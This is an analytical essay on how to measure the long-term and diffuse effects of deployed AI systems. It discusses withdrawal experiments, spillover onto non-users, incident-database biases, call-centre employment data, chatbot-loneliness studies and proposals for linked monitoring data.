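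Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true saving is 25%. If she keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of an experiment, the experiment will find a saving of about 17%. A study of harm could be biased in the same way, because the people who depend most on a chatbot are probably the least willing to join a group that must go without it.

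METR is considering six other approaches. It could run shorter and more intense experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could assign each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI, which would stop them from choosing tasks selectively but give them more reason to refuse to take part. The other three are observational data, questionnaires and tests of the AI agents. These approaches may well fix the measurement of productivity, where a task takes hours. They are much less help with effects that take years, because a shortened experiment would end before those effects appeared.

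Without a control group, even a large experiment can be hard to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Loneliness fell slightly overall, but everybody in the study used the chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave its control group word games while the others talked to Replika, a companion chatbot. This controls for the effect of having a daily task, but it doesn't by itself keep the control group away from other chatbots, and a third of the participants in the four-week study by Kirk and colleagues had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year.

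Zhao and colleagues took AI away from existing users because they expect trials of new users to become harder as fewer people remain who don't use it. This creates a selection problem, since participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. Of those in the 14-day group who stayed, 19% did not fully comply.

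Stopping AI use may also not undo the effects of starting. Someone who stops for two weeks after three years of use still has the habits they formed, and may not have recovered friendships they lost. The experiment therefore measures what current users would gain from a break, which could be more or less than what they lost by starting.

### Effects on people who do not use the system

Comparing users with non-users works only if the users' behaviour doesn't affect the non-users. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them use an assistant to write their applications. Employers hire 12% of the users and 8% of the others. The assistant seems to raise an applicant's chances by four percentage points, and it may do so for any one applicant. But because there are still only 100 jobs, employers would hire 10% of applicants whether everybody used the assistant or nobody did, so its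 effect on applicants as a whole is zero.

The deactivation experiment had a spillover of this kind. In about 8% of the 14-day group's written answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes, for example, or brainstormed with colleagues. This affected those relatives and colleagues too, but nobody surveyed them. If a whole town gave up AI, each person would both ask for more help and receive more requests, so the effect on loneliness could be much larger than 0.10, or smaller if people got tired of being asked.

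The standard solution is to assign whole groups, such as workplaces, schools or towns, so that most of the spillover stays inside the group. This takes many more people, because members of a group resemble one another and each additional member adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. With workplaces of 50 people and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The comparison between two versions that needed 12,500 people would then need about 43,000, in some 870 workplaces. Effects that cross between workplaces, such as competition for jobs, would still escape it.

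### Harm that no incident report contains

Incident databases collect cases in which AI has caused harm, or nearly did. Like the reports that companies send to regulators, they are useful for finding out what can go wrong but can't show how often it does. The number of entries in a year is roughly

entries = N × f × h × c

where N is the year's uses, f and h are as in the formula for R_t, and c is the probability that a harmful case reaches the database. The databases record neither N nor c.

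The share of harms that gets reported is especially unstable. Attendees at the workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and each database applies its own criteria for what to include. Journalists favour new stories. Suppose an assistant harms 100 people in its first year and journalists report 20 of the cases. In the second year it harms 1,000, but journalists report only ten because the story is now familiar. The database would show harm falling by half, although it had actually risen tenfold.

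Better reporting would help with cases like these, but it would miss harm that can't be identified in any individual. Suppose an assistant with 10 million users raises their yearly risk of depression from 10% to 10.5%. That is 50,000 additional cases a year, a serious public health problem. But of the 1.05 million users who become depressed, only one in 21 would have stayed well without the assistant. No patient, doctor or lawyer could tell which ones, so no one would know which cases to report. Researchers could detect the rise by comparing users with non-users, but they would need about 58,000 people in each group, and the groups would have to be alike in every other way that affects depression.

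For example, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that AI's effects on the US labour market may be appearing as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment. Somebody who would have got a job that no employer ever advertised has no specific loss to complain about, whereas a worker who loses a job to software may know it and complain.

Delay makes these effects even harder to evaluate. Trainee pharmacists at the chain in the earlier example might rely on the assistant for drug interactions and never learn them properly. The harm might appear five years later, during an outage, in a shop that has since switched to another product, and whoever wrote the incident report would probably blame the pharmacist.

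### Two opposite trends in call-centre jobs

Industry-wide statistics capture diffuse effects, but AI is only one of many things that affect them. Call centres are a good test because chatbots can plainly answer customers' questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

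The Philippine contact center industry grew from 1.62 million workers in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, with 1.73 million expected in 2026, according to industry association figures reported in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026). Industry leaders attribute part of this growth to AI, so people in the same industry can see AI as a cause of opposite trends.

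They may both be right, since companies could be automating some of the work in rich countries and moving some of the rest abroad. One economist told Fortune (2026) that AI may be making it easier to trade labour across countries by lowering language barriers. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%.

The Philippine job total can't show AI's effect on employment, as an economist points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and hiring might have been stronger without automation. The industry added about 60,000 jobs, but nobody observed how many it would have added without AI. If that number was 100,000, AI reduced job growth by 40,000, and if it was 30,000, AI increased job growth by 30,000. Proposed American rules against moving call centres abroad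 make AI's effect even harder to isolate, since clients may postpone expansion before any rule takes effect.

Revelio Labs also makes a more informative comparison, between call-centre employment and other office and administrative jobs in middle-income countries. The two used to move in step, but after the launch of ChatGPT, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing. A general recession is an unlikely explanation because it would probably have hurt both. Causes specific to call centres, such as better self-service websites, could still explain the difference.

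The comparison group is affected too. Revelio Labs finds that half of the call-centre workers in these countries who leave move to other customer service, sales or office jobs. Suppose 100,000 people leave call centres and 50,000 of them take newly created office jobs. The gap between the two groups widens by 150,000, although call centres lost only 100,000 workers. Spillover and entangled causes then both distort the measured gap.

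More detailed data can remove some rival explanations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, even after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The result also held after excluding technology firms and jobs that can be done remotely. This is stronger evidence than an industry total, because a cause other than AI would have to affect young workers in exposed jobs but largely spare their older colleagues in the same firms.

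This evidence still does not prove that AI caused the employment gap. According to The Straits Times, a later Stanford study with payroll data up to June 2026 found a similar gap, due largely to weaker hiring, but presented its results as early and descriptive rather than causal. A 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment.

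### What studies of chatbot users have found

Research on loneliness and wellbeing has come closest to measuring long-term effects with proper experiments. Besides the studies already described, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app, at several universities over a semester. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and surveyed them again about a year later.

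| Study | What the researchers varied | People and duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | 981 for four weeks | Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic, memory and number of sessions | 3,534 for four weeks | Attachment grew, with no discernible psychosocial benefit |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Access to the app | Students, for a semester | Loneliness fell slightly faster with the app |
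| Zhao and colleagues | Length of the break from AI | 625 for two weeks, with a later follow-up | A longer break reduced loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | 1,182 at first, 439 after a year | Sustained use went with lower wellbeing |

Only one study lasted a year, and it was the only one without random assignment. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and that those who continued had lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. These associations were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each path through continued use, and intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so the cause may run the other way, with unhappy people seeing less of their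 friends and turning to a chatbot as a result. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey.

The finding by Fang and colleagues about heavy use has a similar weakness. They randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk longer. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, so the experiment also provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a chatbot.

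The deactivation experiment is better evidence of cause, but it has limits beyond its selection of participants. Zhao and colleagues planned it to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and the effect they found was a third of that. Small effects that only just reach significance in a study of this size are often overestimates. However, the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment still showed a difference in loneliness, of 0.16. By then the 14-day group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, which had not been apparent when the break ended. Some effects may therefore take longer than two weeks to emerge, though with so many outcomes measured, the later differences could also be due to chance.

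The Flourish result seems to contradict the rest, since students with the app became less lonely. The app probably had this effect because it encourages people to do things with others, such as expressing gratitude to them. A chatbot that sends people to their friends is a different treatment from one that replaces those friends, so it makes little sense to average the two into one effect of "AI". A general-purpose assistant may do either, depending on the user and the version.

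### Panels, staggered releases and linked data

Researchers could survey the same people every few months for years, recording which system and version they use each time. This can capture slow effects, and questions can be added as new concerns arise. Comparing each person's answers before and after a change of system or version accounts for stable differences between people, but not for changes in their lives, such as a divorce that leads both to loneliness and to more chatbot use. Participants also drop out, as they did in the Character.AI study, and those who leave may be the worst affected.

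Staggered releases make it easier to identify cause. Suppose the provider of the invented assistant introduces a new memory feature in 12 regions, one a month, in random order. Regions still waiting serve as the control group. Other updates reach all the regions at once, so they largely cancel out of the comparison, and releasing the feature to whole regions prevents much of the spillover. But the control group shrinks every month. By the eleventh month only one region is still waiting, so all the evidence about the effect of 11 months' use comes from comparing that region with the first. To measure the effect over five years, the provider would have to withhold the feature from some regions for that long, which few companies would accept if their competitors already offered it. The result would also apply only to the memory feature, because the assistant itself is already in use in every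 region and so has no control group.

Linking usage records to registers of health, employment or education would solve the sample-size problem. A study that needs 58,000 people in each group is impractical with surveys but ordinary for a national register. Registers also record outcomes years later, including those the press never reports. The payroll study has excellent data on jobs, but it identifies exposure to AI by occupation, not by whether a given worker or employer used it. Linked records would add data on actual use, if people consented or the law allowed it. They would not explain why some people use AI heavily and others don't, so they would work best combined with a staggered release. Registers also contain only what governments already collect, which generally doesn't include data on loneliness.

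Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose a broader version of this, in which governments would link data on integration, use and impacts. Companies that host models would report total use by industry and region. Application developers would report what people use the systems for and, with users' consent, share anonymised chat logs. Governments would combine these with incident reports, economic statistics and surveys of affected groups. They cite the FDA as a precedent, since it monitors a drug's effects across the population alongside reports from individual doctors, and can require a new warning or take the drug off the market.

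The most immediate gain would be a count of how often each industry uses the system. Analysts could then divide the number of incidents reported in hospitals by the number of times hospitals used the system. The result would not be the true incident rate, because many incidents would go unreported, but it would help analysts avoid mistaking increased use for increased danger. Regional figures would let economists check whether employment changed more where people adopted AI faster. If the records included dates and version numbers, analysts could also look for changes after particular releases.

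Stein and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. Figures on industries and regions could reveal market gaps to competitors. People who know that researchers will read their chats may behave differently or opt out. Companies that have to report how much misuse they detect have a reason to detect less. Industry-funded monitoring can also be poor without the right incentives.

Their proposal is a position paper and does not test whether the linked data would reveal a real effect. They write that analysts could infer causal connections from the data, but this seems too optimistic if the data are all they have. Regions that adopt AI quickly are probably richer, younger and more urban, so their employment would have developed differently even without AI. Linked data would reduce the problem of missing cases and missing counts, but analysts would still have to create or find a fair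 comparison group. For a new kind of system, that means recording how people are doing before its release, because nobody can collect those measurements afterwards.
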